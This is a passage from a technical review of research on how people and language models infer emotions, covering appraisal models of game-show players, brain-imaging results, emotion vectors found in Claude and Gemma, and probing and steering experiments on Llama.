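where $M$ is the player's winnings, $\pi$ is what she expected to win from the game before she knew the size of the pot, $A$ is how much more she got than the other player, and $D$ is how much less. The weights $\omega$ say how much she cares about each, and $v$ compresses large sums, so that the second $50,000 matters less than the first. She averages over what she thinks the other player will do and usually picks the choice with the higher expected value. Because the game is on television, the full model adds three weights for how much she cares what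 her choice will make people think of her.

The observer sees only the choice and has to work backwards. If $\omega$ stands for all six weights, $b$ for the player's belief about the other player and $a$ for her choice, then

$$P(\omega, b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \omega, b)\,P(\omega, b).$$

A player who cared only about money would steal, since stealing never pays less than splitting. Choosing to split is therefore evidence that a player cares about fairness or reputation and expects the other player to split too. The inferences people made after seeing a single choice were much the same as the model's output.

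The model computes appraisals by comparing the outcome with what a player wanted, what she expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. Suppose Nadia splits and Omar steals. She has nothing and Omar has everything, which is bad by her own values. She probably expected him to split, so the result is also much worse than she expected. If Omar had split, she would have won $50,000. If she had stolen, she would still have won nothing, but so would he. Comparisons like these give 19 appraisal variables.

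The model computes each emotion as a weighted sum of the appraisals, passed through a curve that keeps the result within the rating scale. The researchers fitted the weights to 554 observers' predictions of 20 emotions rather than defining the emotions by hand. In the fitted model, gratitude is higher when the player wins more than she expected, and higher still when the other player could have taken the money but did not.

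Houlihan and colleagues then tested the model against 1,512 other observers, who predicted emotions for 20 players not used to fit the model. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which equals 1 only if the model's numbers match people's exactly. The full model scored 0.854.

They also tested versions of the model with parts removed. One version did not update its estimate of a player's beliefs and preferences after seeing her choice. It still calculated appraisals, but from what players in general want and expect. Its agreement fell to 0.762, and it did markedly worse on envy, surprise, relief, gratitude, pride and joy. Another version kept only the money won and how it compared with expectations, and scored 0.663. It did badly on guilt, envy, gratitude and respect. It also failed to reproduce observers' predictions that a player who shared the pot would feel about as much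 joy as one who took all of it. But this version had only two appraisals and no comparisons with other possible choices, so the whole drop can't be attributed to missing social values.

The score of 0.762 shows that a system can agree well with people on average without inferring what a particular person wants, because most of the variation comes from the outcome of the game. The full model's lead was much larger when Houlihan and colleagues compared predictions for a particular player with those for an unspecified player in the same situation. It scored 0.439 on these differences, versus 0.089 without updating from choices and 0.116 with money alone. For language models too, differences between people in the same situation are therefore a more demanding test of mental-state inference than average accuracy.

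### Event features and brain activity

Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, tested how well people infer emotions from 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. In one story, an airline loses a traveller's camping gear and refuses to compensate her. In another, a woman is called into her boss's office just after her company announces large cuts. Online readers chose one of the 20 emotion labels for each story and picked the intended one 65% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

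The researchers compared three ways of describing the stories. The first used 38 event features from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally. The second used how strongly the character felt six basic emotions, and the third used only valence and arousal. Separate groups of people rated the stories on these scales. A classifier trained on the event-feature ratings chose the right label for 57% of new stories, reliably more than classifiers trained on either of the other sets of ratings, although its lead over the basic emotions was less clear-cut.

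Skerry and Saxe also scanned the brains of 22 people while they read the stories. They concentrated on regions that are active when people think about other minds. For every pair of emotions, they measured how different the patterns of brain activity were and how different the two emotions were under each description. They then correlated the two sets of differences. These are the average correlations for two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead:

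| Description of the stories | Number of scales | Dorsal part | Middle part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event features | 38 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Valence and arousal | 2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Basic emotions | 6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The event features' advantage was statistically reliable in both parts. Having more scales doesn't explain it, since the researchers fitted no weights when they compared the differences. A set of ten features did almost as well as all 38. The correlations were small, partly because brain scans are noisy. With all the participants' data combined, those for event features rose to 0.28 and 0.21.

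These results show how emotions are arranged relative to one another. Like cosine similarities in a language model, they do not show that the brain infers emotions from event features. Skerry and Saxe leave open whether the regions represent attributed emotions specifically or hold more general knowledge that people use to infer them. The ratings may also depend on the emotion already inferred, since someone who has decided that a character is angry may be more likely to say that another person acted on purpose.

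The event features also fell short of people's 65% accuracy. Some relevant features may be missing from the list, but Skerry and Saxe see a more basic problem, which is that a list can miss the order of events. Eating a whole cake and then promising to keep to a diet suggests a different feeling from promising first and then eating the cake, because only the second person has broken a promise.

Recent evidence suggests that the brain also keeps a simpler map of emotions, based on valence and arousal. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) scanned people as they followed changes in these two dimensions through a series of faces or phrases, and found that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented positions in this space with a grid-like code. Because the task was built around valence and arousal, the result does not show that people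 use only these two dimensions to understand a story. This is also the region where Skerry and Saxe's event features did not give the best account. People may have both a map of emotions and a theory of what causes them.

### How the models do on the five tests

The model for "Split or Steal" is built so that the players' choices affect the predicted emotions only through appraisals. It is less certain whether people's inferences work this way. Removing the inference about preferences made the model fit people's judgments less well, which is indirect evidence that people make that inference. But nobody held an observer's idea of Nadia's preferences fixed while changing her choice. Ong and colleagues also say that their kind of model describes the conclusions an ideal reasoner would reach, without claiming that people reach them by the same process.

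The last step of the model is surprisingly close to a layout, because each emotion depends on a weighted sum of appraisals. The more complex reasoning comes earlier, when the model infers what each player expected and what would have happened otherwise. That is why stealing leads to more guilt when the other player has split, while the cash won is still a reason for joy. A language model that maps appraisals to emotions linearly could therefore be doing something similar to the process this theory attributes to people, provided that it had first inferred the appraisals from the person's situation, beliefs and goals.

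The gambling experiments give the clearest evidence of reasoning in both directions. Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, extended this to facial expressions. They predicted which event observers would name as the cause of an expression by comparing the emotions people saw in the expression with those people predicted for various events. The predictions were close to observers' judgements, even though no parameters were fitted to those judgements. Other forms of reasoning about emotions have had less attention. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, still listed hypothetical and counterfactual reasoning as future work.

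The weakest point of these models is transfer to new situations. The gambling model worked for new observers and a new question, but with the same 50 results. The "Split or Steal" model worked for new players in the same game. Its designers chose which preferences mattered, and they left out hope and fear because they were modelling reactions to a known result. To apply the model to the story about the boss's office, someone would first have to specify what is at stake for the woman and what she expects. Skerry and Saxe's features apply to many more situations, but people had to supply the ratings.

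The game connects emotions with wants and beliefs. Nadia wrongly expected Omar to split, and the model uses her mistake to predict her surprise. But she has seen his choice by the time she reacts. Neither game includes someone like Ben, who is unhappy because he still believes something false.

### Where stereotypes come in

Observers often know too little about a person to infer what she wants. To study how they respond in such cases, Houlihan and colleagues paired each of the 20 test players with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google, a doctor volunteering in South Africa, or a city council member about to run for the state senate. The descriptions did not include the player's feelings about sharing money, but observers nevertheless attributed different values and expectations to different players. They thought the engineer cared more than the council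 member about not being taken advantage of, even when both had chosen to split. When the other player stole, both the observers and the model predicted more envy for the engineer than for the council member.

People can thus use a stereotype within the theory, as a starting estimate of someone's preferences from which they reason as usual. They can also bypass the theory, if they simply associate engineers with envy. Houlihan and colleagues asked one group of observers about the players' preferences and another about the players' emotions, so that answers to one set of questions would not influence answers to the other. Using the preference ratings, the model predicted how emotion judgements differed between players with a correlation of 0.47. This supports the explanation based on preferences, although a generally good or bad impression of a player could have influenced both groups.

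Observers also disagreed about how much a player's photograph and job should matter, and for some players their predictions hardly differed from those for an unspecified player. Houlihan and colleagues did not check whether real people who fit such descriptions would feel what observers predicted. A language model that closely matched these judgements would also have to reproduce the stereotypes in them.

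## How emotion representations are arranged inside language models

Skerry and Saxe had ratings of the same stories for event features and for valence and arousal, so they could compare how well each set described brain activity. Researchers who study language models have mostly measured only valence and arousal. They consistently find that emotion vectors differ mainly in valence, with arousal second and less reliable. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether appraisal dimensions such as agency and certainty would describe the arrangement better, but there are signs that valence and arousal leave out something important.

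### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked the model to write paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the hidden states over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all stories about emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

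$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k.$$

Every topic occurs with every emotion, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of topic. The researchers also removed the directions in which hidden states vary most on emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect features unrelated to emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They built the vectors without any ratings, so any match with human ratings does not come from fitting the vectors to them.

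Similar emotions have similar vectors. Fear is close to anxiety and sadness is close to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the main ways the 171 vectors differ. This method finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first component accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and runs from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones.

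In an earlier study, people had rated the valence and arousal of 45 of the emotions. Across these 45, positions on the first component correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions on the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Valence ratings therefore account for about 66% of the variation in the first component (0.81 squared), and arousal ratings for about 44% of the variation in the second (0.66 squared).

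Sofroniew and colleagues call these findings "not particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might show similar structure if applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone. They treat the result as a sanity check on the emotion vectors. It is modest evidence about how the model reasons.

### Valence and arousal in other models

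Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, which anyone can inspect because its weights are public. He used the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant, with the same list of emotions and a new set of 205,200 stories by Claude. The first two components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal at 0.72 and 0.67. With only 45 rated emotions, the difference between 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could be due to chance.

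Hollowell considers the valence result replicated, but not the arousal result. Arousal matched the second component only in the later layers, and only when he computed the components from all 171 emotions instead of the 45 rated ones. His follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), covers six versions of Gemma 2, with and without assistant training at each of three sizes. Valence was again steadier than arousal.

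| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2, six versions | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, best layers | 0.76 and 0.83 | At most 0.45 |

The last row comes from *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which also shows that the correlation with arousal depends on which model wrote the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but stayed below 0.21 with Apertus's. Claude wrote the stories for the other two rows, so strictly speaking, those rows show how Claude and Gemma represent emotion as Claude portrays it.

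Two other groups used text written by people. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, start from Russell's theory that valence and arousal describe a basic state called core affect, which becomes an emotion such as excitement when someone attributes it to a cause and puts it in a familiar category. They therefore keep the two axes separate from the emotion labels. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from Reddit comments that people had labelled, then used regression to find the combinations of principal components that best predicted the labels' valence and arousal ratings.

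In Llama 3.1 8B, a single component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, while no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Valence and arousal axes made by mixing components reached 0.97 and 0.87, but a regression can easily fit 27 points closely. On 44,728 English words not used to fit the axes, the valence axis correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 and the arousal axis at only 0.23. Single words may give little information about arousal, since intensity often depends on the situation. The 27 emotions formed a rough circle on the two axes, as they do in Russell's model of human affect, and Sun and colleagues found similar circles in two Qwen3 models.

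Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for a low-dimensional emotion space without fitting it to ratings. They rewrote neutral sentences to express various emotions and extracted the main directions in which a model's hidden states differed across the original and rewritten sentences. They then compared the results with eight datasets of human-written text in several languages, including tweets, news headlines and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On average, an emotion's directions in human-written and synthetic text had a cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the model. Distances matched less well, and for several datasets they were badly distorted in many layers. Reichman and colleagues call the space universal, but their results support this description better for directions than for distances.

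All these methods treat emotions as straight directions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that the structure is nonlinear but a linear description approximates it well.

### What separates anger from fear

Anger and fear both feel bad and involve agitation, so a map of valence and arousal would put them close together. Appraisal theorists separate them by agency and certainty. A tenant who is angry that her landlord kept her deposit without reason knows what has happened and whom to blame. A tenant who is afraid because she hears somebody trying her door at night doesn't know what will happen next or whether she can do anything about it.

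People's understanding of emotion words reflects such differences. In *The World of Emotions Is Not Two-Dimensional*, Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues (2007) studied how 144 features, including appraisals, bodily changes, facial expressions and urges to act, apply to emotion words in three languages. They needed four dimensions to represent the similarities and differences in meaning, listed here in order of importance: pleasantness, control (or potency), arousal, and unpredictability. Control is related to agency but distinct from it, since one can blame somebody and still feel powerless. Unpredictability is close to the uncertainty that appraisal theorists associate with fear. If language models arrange emotions as people do, something like control should matter at least as much as arousal.

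The vectors separate anger from fear. When Hollowell sorted Gemma's 171 vectors into ten groups by similarity, "hostile anger" and "fear and overwhelm" were among the groups that best matched Claude's. On average, 95% of the ten nearest neighbours of an emotion in the core of the anger group were in the same group, compared with about 89% in the fear region. Valence and arousal alone would not obviously produce two such distinct groups. In Claude, the first two components account for 41% of the variance, leaving 59% for other differences among the emotions.

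The second component may not be pure arousal either. In Gemma, "playful", "outraged" and "indignant" are at its active end, while "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" are at the negative end of the first component. Terror is at least as intense as indignation, so it should also be near the top of a pure arousal scale. Playful and indignant people tend to feel able to act, and terrified people don't, so the second component could partly reflect a sense of control. This is only a guess based on the words at the ends of the scales, and neither study tested it.

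None of these studies has clearly recovered agency or certainty from the arrangement of emotions without first training on appraisal ratings. Reichman and colleagues came closest. Hollowell describes their leading components as resembling valence and dominance (how much control someone has), but the resemblance is qualitative, and dominance does not indicate who caused the event. Tak and colleagues found that emotion vectors in Llama line up with appraisal vectors, but they had trained the appraisal vectors on people's ratings. Such training can find a direction that predicts agency even if agency is a minor part of how the model arranges emotions.

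A direct comparison would be fairly easy. Researchers could repeat Skerry and Saxe's analysis with the distances between the vectors of emotions $i$ and $j$,

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \cos(v_i, v_j),$$

in place of the differences in brain activity, and see whether people's appraisal ratings match those distances better than valence and arousal do. Hollowell has published his vectors, and standard word lists already include ratings of dominance, so researchers could check that dimension without collecting any new data. A better match for appraisals would show that valence and arousal are too coarse a description. As *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) points out, the links reported so far between models' emotion representations and human psychology concern broad trends, and do not establish a detailed correspondence.

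### Trees of emotion words

Emotions can also be arranged by how general they are. Optimism, for example, is a kind of joy. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for such relations in models' next-word probabilities. They added "The emotion in this sentence is" to the end of 5,000 descriptions of situations written by GPT-4o, and recorded the probability the model gave to each of 135 emotion words.

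If $Y_{ni}$ is the probability of word $i$ after description $n$, the overlap between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = \sum_n Y_{ni}\,Y_{nj}.$$

The overlap is high when the model gives both words a high probability after the same descriptions. Suppose the overlap between optimism and joy is 30, optimism's overlaps with all words add up to 50, and joy's add up to 300. Joy then accounts for 60% of optimism's total, while optimism accounts for 10% of joy's. If 60% is above a chosen threshold, the method makes optimism a branch of joy.

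The trees grew deeper and broader from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B and 405B versions, while the much smaller GPT-2 had no meaningful tree. In the large models, related emotions tended to share a parent, much as they do in a hierarchy psychologists derived from human judgements. In a separate test, Llama 405B identified broad groups of emotions more reliably than specific emotions. It chose the intended word from 135 options in only 15.2% of scenarios, but chose a word from the correct group, out of six, in 87.1%.

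These trees describe the model's answers, not its hidden states. They show which emotion words the model applies to the same situations, but not why. Okawa and colleagues also obtained a tree when they applied the method to wine aromas. A model can therefore have a sensible hierarchy where appraisals play no part, so a hierarchy of emotions is weak evidence for a theory of what causes emotions.

### Semantic primes instead of appraisals

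Even if appraisals described the arrangement well, some researchers would want to break emotions down further. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) presents appraisals as only a "partial reduction" of emotions. One can describe guilt as unpleasantness plus responsibility, but unpleasantness is itself an emotional notion. The paper instead uses what Wierzbicka and her colleagues call semantic primes, the basic words in her definitions. Guilt becomes roughly "I did something bad; I feel bad because of this", together with a wish that it hadn't happened.

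To find directions for 32 of the roughly 65 primes, the author trained probes on pairs of similar sentences, such as "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". The probes could detect at least 30 of the primes in each of four models. The author then built a direction for each of four emotions by adding the directions for the primes in its definition, and used these directions to steer Llama 3.2 1B. The next table shows the average increase in the target emotion's score, measured before the model converts scores to probabilities.

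| Direction added | Increase in the emotion's score |
|---|---|
| The emotion's own vector | 9.80 |
| Combination of primes | 3.73 |
| Single best prime | 3.62 |
| Combination of appraisals | 2.11 |
| Single best appraisal | 1.29 |
| Random concept | 0.02 |

Primes steered this model better than appraisals did. But a single prime worked almost as well as the whole combination, so there is little evidence that the model combined the primes into a definition. In Gemma 2 9B the combination had almost no effect (0.02), so the result may be specific to one small model.

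Primes do not describe the arrangement of emotion vectors well either. In Llama 3.2 1B, the combined prime directions were nearly at right angles to the vectors of the emotions they were supposed to define (average cosine 0.04). A classifier given only a hidden state's projections onto the 32 prime directions identified the emotion with an accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for 32 random directions. The author concludes that the model uses up the primes in its middle layers to compute the emotion. This would explain why few of them remain readable later, but the paper does not trace the computation.

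The four models also chose the right emotion out of 13 for 54% to 85% of the definitions written in primes, compared with 25% to 42% of the descriptions written in terms of appraisals. The paper acknowledges that this comparison depends on how well its author wrote the appraisal descriptions. The results show that the models understand Wierzbicka's definitions, but not that they use them to understand an ordinary story.

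The objection to appraisals is also weaker than it looks. "I feel bad" is hardly less emotional than "unpleasant", so the definition of guilt in primes has much the same problem. An explanation can also be useful even if its concepts can be defined further. Appraisal theory explains why the same damage makes one person feel guilty and another angry, whether or not "unpleasant" has a simpler definition.

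The two accounts agree about agency. In Wierzbicka's system, replacing "I" with "someone" in "I did something bad" turns the definition of guilt into one close to anger. Of the 18 primes tested, probes could still clearly read only "someone" and "feel" where Llama produces its answer. The probe for "someone" was trained on sentence pairs without appraisal ratings, so this is a small piece of evidence that the model keeps information about agency there. But a probe could read "someone" even if agency were not one of the main dimensions on which emotions differ. In probes trained on appraisal ratings, valence dominated and agency was weaker. Anger scores correlated at only 0.15 with scores for other people's responsibility and at −0.30 with scores for one's own responsibility.

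### How word counts can produce the same arrangement

Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that much of this structure would appear without a large model, and Hollowell tested the idea. Before a model's first layer, each token has a fixed embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. He averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each story and then built emotion vectors in the usual way. If $x_w$ is the embedding of token $w$, $f_{w,e}$ its average frequency in stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar f_w$ its frequency averaged over all emotions, then before any further cleaning

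$$v_e = \sum_w (f_{w,e} - \bar f_w)\,x_w.$$

In this formula, the emotion affects the result only through how often each word occurs. Word order makes no difference, so "she blamed him" and "him blamed she" give the same result.

The vectors from before the first layer already had much of the structure. "Afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960, compared with 0.987 in the layer that Hollowell used for his main analysis. The first component correlated with human valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 in that layer. The stories were supposed to avoid naming their emotion, and none of the 300 he checked named it, so the similarity comes from the other words in them. The correlation with arousal, however, was only 0.18 before the first layer and rose to 0.67 later. In a follow-up, Hollowell found much the same in all six versions of Gemma 2.

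The embeddings are learned in training, so they contain more than raw counts. But researchers had also found valence in simpler word embeddings. Hollowell cites work by Hollis and Westbury in which valence, but not arousal, was among the main components.

An invented example shows how little is needed. Suppose that stories about three emotions contain these words, on average, the following number of times:

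| Word | Anger | Fear | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shouted | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Laughed | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If we treat each column as a vector and subtract the average of the three, anger and fear have a cosine of 0.10, and each has a cosine of −0.74 with joy. The first principal component separates joy from the other two and accounts for 79% of the variance, so we would naturally call it valence. The second separates anger from fear and accounts for the remaining 21%. We might call it control, since people tend to shout when they feel able to confront somebody and hide when they don't. This arrangement resembles the one appraisal theory describes, although the calculation uses only word counts.

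How people write about emotions reflects what causes those emotions, so word co-occurrence will reflect the causes too. Even if agency or certainty were among the main components of a model's emotion representations, the arrangement could still reflect only which words tend to occur together.

Arousal becomes much clearer in the later layers, and valence somewhat clearer. Co-occurrence could produce this improvement without any use of appraisals, because a model can learn which phrases, events and kinds of people tend to appear with which emotions, as well as which single words do.

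### Meaning in context

Sofroniew and colleagues also found evidence that Claude's emotion vectors depend on what a passage means. They varied only the dose in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." The dose changed how strongly several emotion vectors were active just before the model's reply.

In a related prompt, a user says she feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, reports that all her pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Where the dose appears, the early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active for the larger dose, which is life-threatening, and the gap was largest just before the reply. The model must have combined the number with learned information about the drug.

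But this user isn't terrified. She says she feels great, and she seems unaware of the danger. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activation as an assessment of the situation and preparation for a concerned reply, not as a representation of her feelings. The activation is therefore evidence that something like an evaluation of danger affects the emotion vectors, but not that the model infers a person's emotion from that person's own evaluation. The dangers of an overdose are also well known, so this is an easier test of transfer than the white and black shells.

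Context can also change how the model processes identical words. In two versions of another prompt, a user says that things in her marriage have lately been "really good" or "really hard", then describes an anniversary party in the same words. The early layers hardly differed between the two versions on the party description, but the later layers continued to differ. The vector for "happy" was considerably more active before the reply when the marriage was going well.

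Negation has a similar effect. When a user says he is not feeling an emotion, the early layers activate that emotion's vector at the emotion word much as they do when he says he is feeling it. By the late layers, the activation has dropped to nearly zero in the negated version but remains high in the other. Adding "not" would barely change an average of word embeddings.

The model also represents which person has which emotion. The researchers wrote 16 passages that give two people different emotions and then mention both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to a calm friend, the vector for "calm" became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weakly active. In conversations, they found separate sets of vectors for the emotions of the person speaking and of the other participant. The two sets point in nearly unrelated directions, but the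 emotions within each are arranged in much the same way. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and both also appeared in conversations between two invented people.

The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current words and the ones about to follow, and do not constantly track anyone's feelings. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it is needed. A probe trained to detect a lasting emotional state did well on conversations like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content.

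Understanding a story requires attributing emotions to the right people, which word counts alone can't do. But the 16 passages state each person's emotion outright, so the model only has to retrieve it. Ben's mistake about the score is a harder case, because a model has to infer how he sees the match.

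## Changing appraisals inside a model

If a model infers Ben's feelings from how he sees the match, changing its representation of his view should change its answer. Tak and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind (Findings of ACL, July 2025). They first looked for the layers in which a model determines the emotion. They then derived appraisal vectors from people's ratings, added them to the model's hidden state, and recorded which emotion the model output.

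They probed and patched ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. To save computing resources, they changed appraisals in only one of them, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B.

### The stories and the allowed answers

Tak and colleagues prompted the models to name the emotions that short texts suggest. The prompt contains two solved examples (the birth of a first child, "joy", and the death of a dog, "sadness"), followed by an event from crowd-enVENT. When Llama could answer with any word, it rarely gave the one the event's writer had chosen, so the researchers compared only its scores for the dataset's 13 labels: joy, pride, surprise, trust, relief, neutral, boredom, sadness, fear, guilt, shame, disgust and anger. With this restriction, the models matched the writer's label on at least roughly 40% of events. People who read the same descriptions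 match it about half the time, and guessing would match it about 7% of the time.

The researchers then kept only the events on which the model and the writer agreed, at least 2,700 for each model, because they wanted to study emotion inference where it works. On these events the writer's label is also the model's answer, so an emotion probe is in effect predicting what the model is about to output. High accuracy near the last layer is therefore unsurprising, and how early the accuracy rises is more informative.

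### Where the answer forms

In all ten models, as in Llama earlier, emotion information settled in the middle layers (around layer 10 in Llama). The researchers patched the models by swapping the outputs of five neighbouring layers at once, because smaller changes didn't work well in larger models. Swapping fewer layers in Llama worked less often, though layer 10 was still the best place to do it. The method locates the process only roughly, since five layers are almost a third of Llama.

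Linear probes had low accuracy in Llama's early layers, but a small neural network with one hidden layer read emotions from those layers considerably better. Both were most accurate at around layer 10. The early layers may therefore contain some information about emotion in a form that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't pick out.

Three further checks support the importance of the middle layers:

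- *Knockout.* The researchers replaced some of the model's internal outputs with zeros, or with random vectors of the same length. Removing the attention outputs of layers 9 to 11 did the most damage to Llama's answers. Removing later attention outputs made little difference.
- *Attention patterns.* Layer 9 is the first layer in which the prompt's last token draws heavily on emotionally important words in the story. Across the dataset, the words that attracted most attention in the middle layers included "pregnant", "promotion" and "spider".
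- *A control task.* The researchers used the same prompt format but asked for the first word of each text. For this task the final layers mattered most, so the format alone does not explain why the middle layers matter for emotions.

The results also held for four wordings of the emotion prompt and for different numbers of solved examples.

### From ratings to appraisal vectors

For each appraisal $a$, Tak and colleagues fitted a separate regression at every layer:

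$$\hat{r}_a = v_a \cdot x + b_a,$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $\hat{r}_a$ is the predicted rating on the five-point scale, and $b_a$ is an offset. The fitted weights $v_a$ are the appraisal vector. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" gave the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" gave 1 and 5. A good other-agency vector should therefore have a larger product with the second story's hidden state than with the first's.

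Predictions of appraisals improved until about layer 10 and then levelled off, as predictions of emotions did, so there is no sign that the model works out the appraisals first and the emotion afterwards. The predictions were also much better for some appraisals than for others. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* repeated the probing on the same model and found that, at best, the probes explained an average of 30% of the variation in people's ratings, with 70% for pleasantness and 65% for unpleasantness. If that average covers all 21 appraisals in the paper, the other 19 averaged only about 26%. A vector for agency is therefore probably rougher than one for pleasantness.

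Tak and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between Llama's emotion vectors and its vectors for pleasantness and other-agency. The signs agreed with appraisal theory in every layer. The values ranged from roughly −0.6 to 0.8 for pleasantness and from −0.2 to 0.6 for other-agency. Their magnitudes were largest in the early layers, began to shrink at around layer 10, and were close to zero in the last layer. Tak and colleagues suggest that appraisals provide a foundation for the emotion representations, and that the two become fully decoupled as the model specialises in its final task.

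That account calls for caution because the cosines were largest in the layers where linear probes read appraisals worst. In those layers, both kinds of probe may rely on the same few words, such as "died" or "won", which would make their vectors similar without any deeper structure.

Nor does a cosine of zero mean that two readings are unrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their values vary together, then the covariance between the emotion score and the predicted appraisal is

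$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_e \cdot x,\; v_a \cdot x) = w_e^{\top}\, \Sigma\, v_a.$$

This can be large even when $w_e$ and $v_a$ are at right angles. In the *Semantic Primes* paper, emotion scores at layer 13 still correlated with predicted appraisals, most strongly with pleasantness and unpleasantness. The vectors may become less aligned in later layers while the information they read stays correlated.

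### Isolating one appraisal

Appraisals overlap, which complicates steering. Events that somebody else caused are often unpleasant in this dataset, so a vector trained to predict other-agency may also point partly towards unpleasantness. Adding it would then change both. To avoid this, Tak and colleagues removed whatever the vector shared with the other appraisal vectors:

$$z_a = v_a - P_{-a}\,v_a, \qquad P_{-a} = V\,(V^{\top}V)^{-1}\,V^{\top}.$$

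The columns of the matrix $V$ are the other appraisal vectors. $P_{-a}\,v_a$ is the closest that any weighted sum of them can come to $v_a$, and $z_a$ is what remains. The researchers scaled the remainder to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\beta$, and added it to the hidden state:

$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a \rVert}.$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the pleasantness vector is $(1, 0)$ and the other-agency vector is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Adding the other-agency vector would lower predicted pleasantness by 0.6. Removing its component along the pleasantness vector, $(-0.6, 0)$, leaves $(0, 0.8)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$ when scaled to unit length. Adding the scaled vector raises predicted other-agency by 0.8 and leaves predicted pleasantness unchanged.

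In general, $z_a$ is orthogonal to every vector in $V$, so the intervention does not change the predicted ratings for those appraisals at the layer where it is applied. It changes the predicted rating for $a$ by $\beta \lVert z_a \rVert$. Since $\lVert z_a \rVert$ differs between appraisals, interventions of equal strength can change appraisals by quite different amounts.

The procedure protects only the appraisals in $V$, and Tak and colleagues used only some of the dataset's scales. The dataset has separate scales for pleasantness and unpleasantness, so if $V$ included unpleasantness, the procedure removed much of what people ordinarily mean by "pleasant" and magnified what was left. The procedure also doesn't remove overlap with the emotions, so $z_a$ may still point partly towards anger or joy.

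To change two appraisals at once, the researchers added or subtracted their vectors before removing the overlap with the rest:

$$z = (I - P)\,(\gamma_1 v_1 + \gamma_2 v_2),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $P$ covers the appraisals to hold fixed, and each $\gamma$ is 1 to raise an appraisal or −1 to lower it. They did not scale the two vectors to the same length first, so the longer one has more influence on the combination.

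### Results at layer 9

Tak and colleagues changed the hidden state at strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and the answers shifted more as the strength increased. Their main results come from changes at layer 9. Each row of the table lists the answers that became more common.

| Change in pleasantness | Change in other-agency | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | – | Joy, pride |
| Lowered | – | Sadness, guilt, anger |
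| – | Raised | Anger |
| – | Lowered | Guilt |
| Raised | Raised | Joy |
| Raised | Lowered | Pride, with no joy left |
| Lowered | Raised | Anger |
| Lowered | Lowered | Guilt and fear, with no anger left |

Tak and colleagues describe the pride result differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they say that combining pleasantness with other-agency produced pride but no joy, which sounds as if they raised both. In the appendix, they say that this happened when they lowered other-agency, in layers 9 to 11. The table follows the appendix because the chart captions are consistent with it, linking pleasant other-agency to joy. That version also makes more sense psychologically, because people are proud of pleasant things they brought about themselves.

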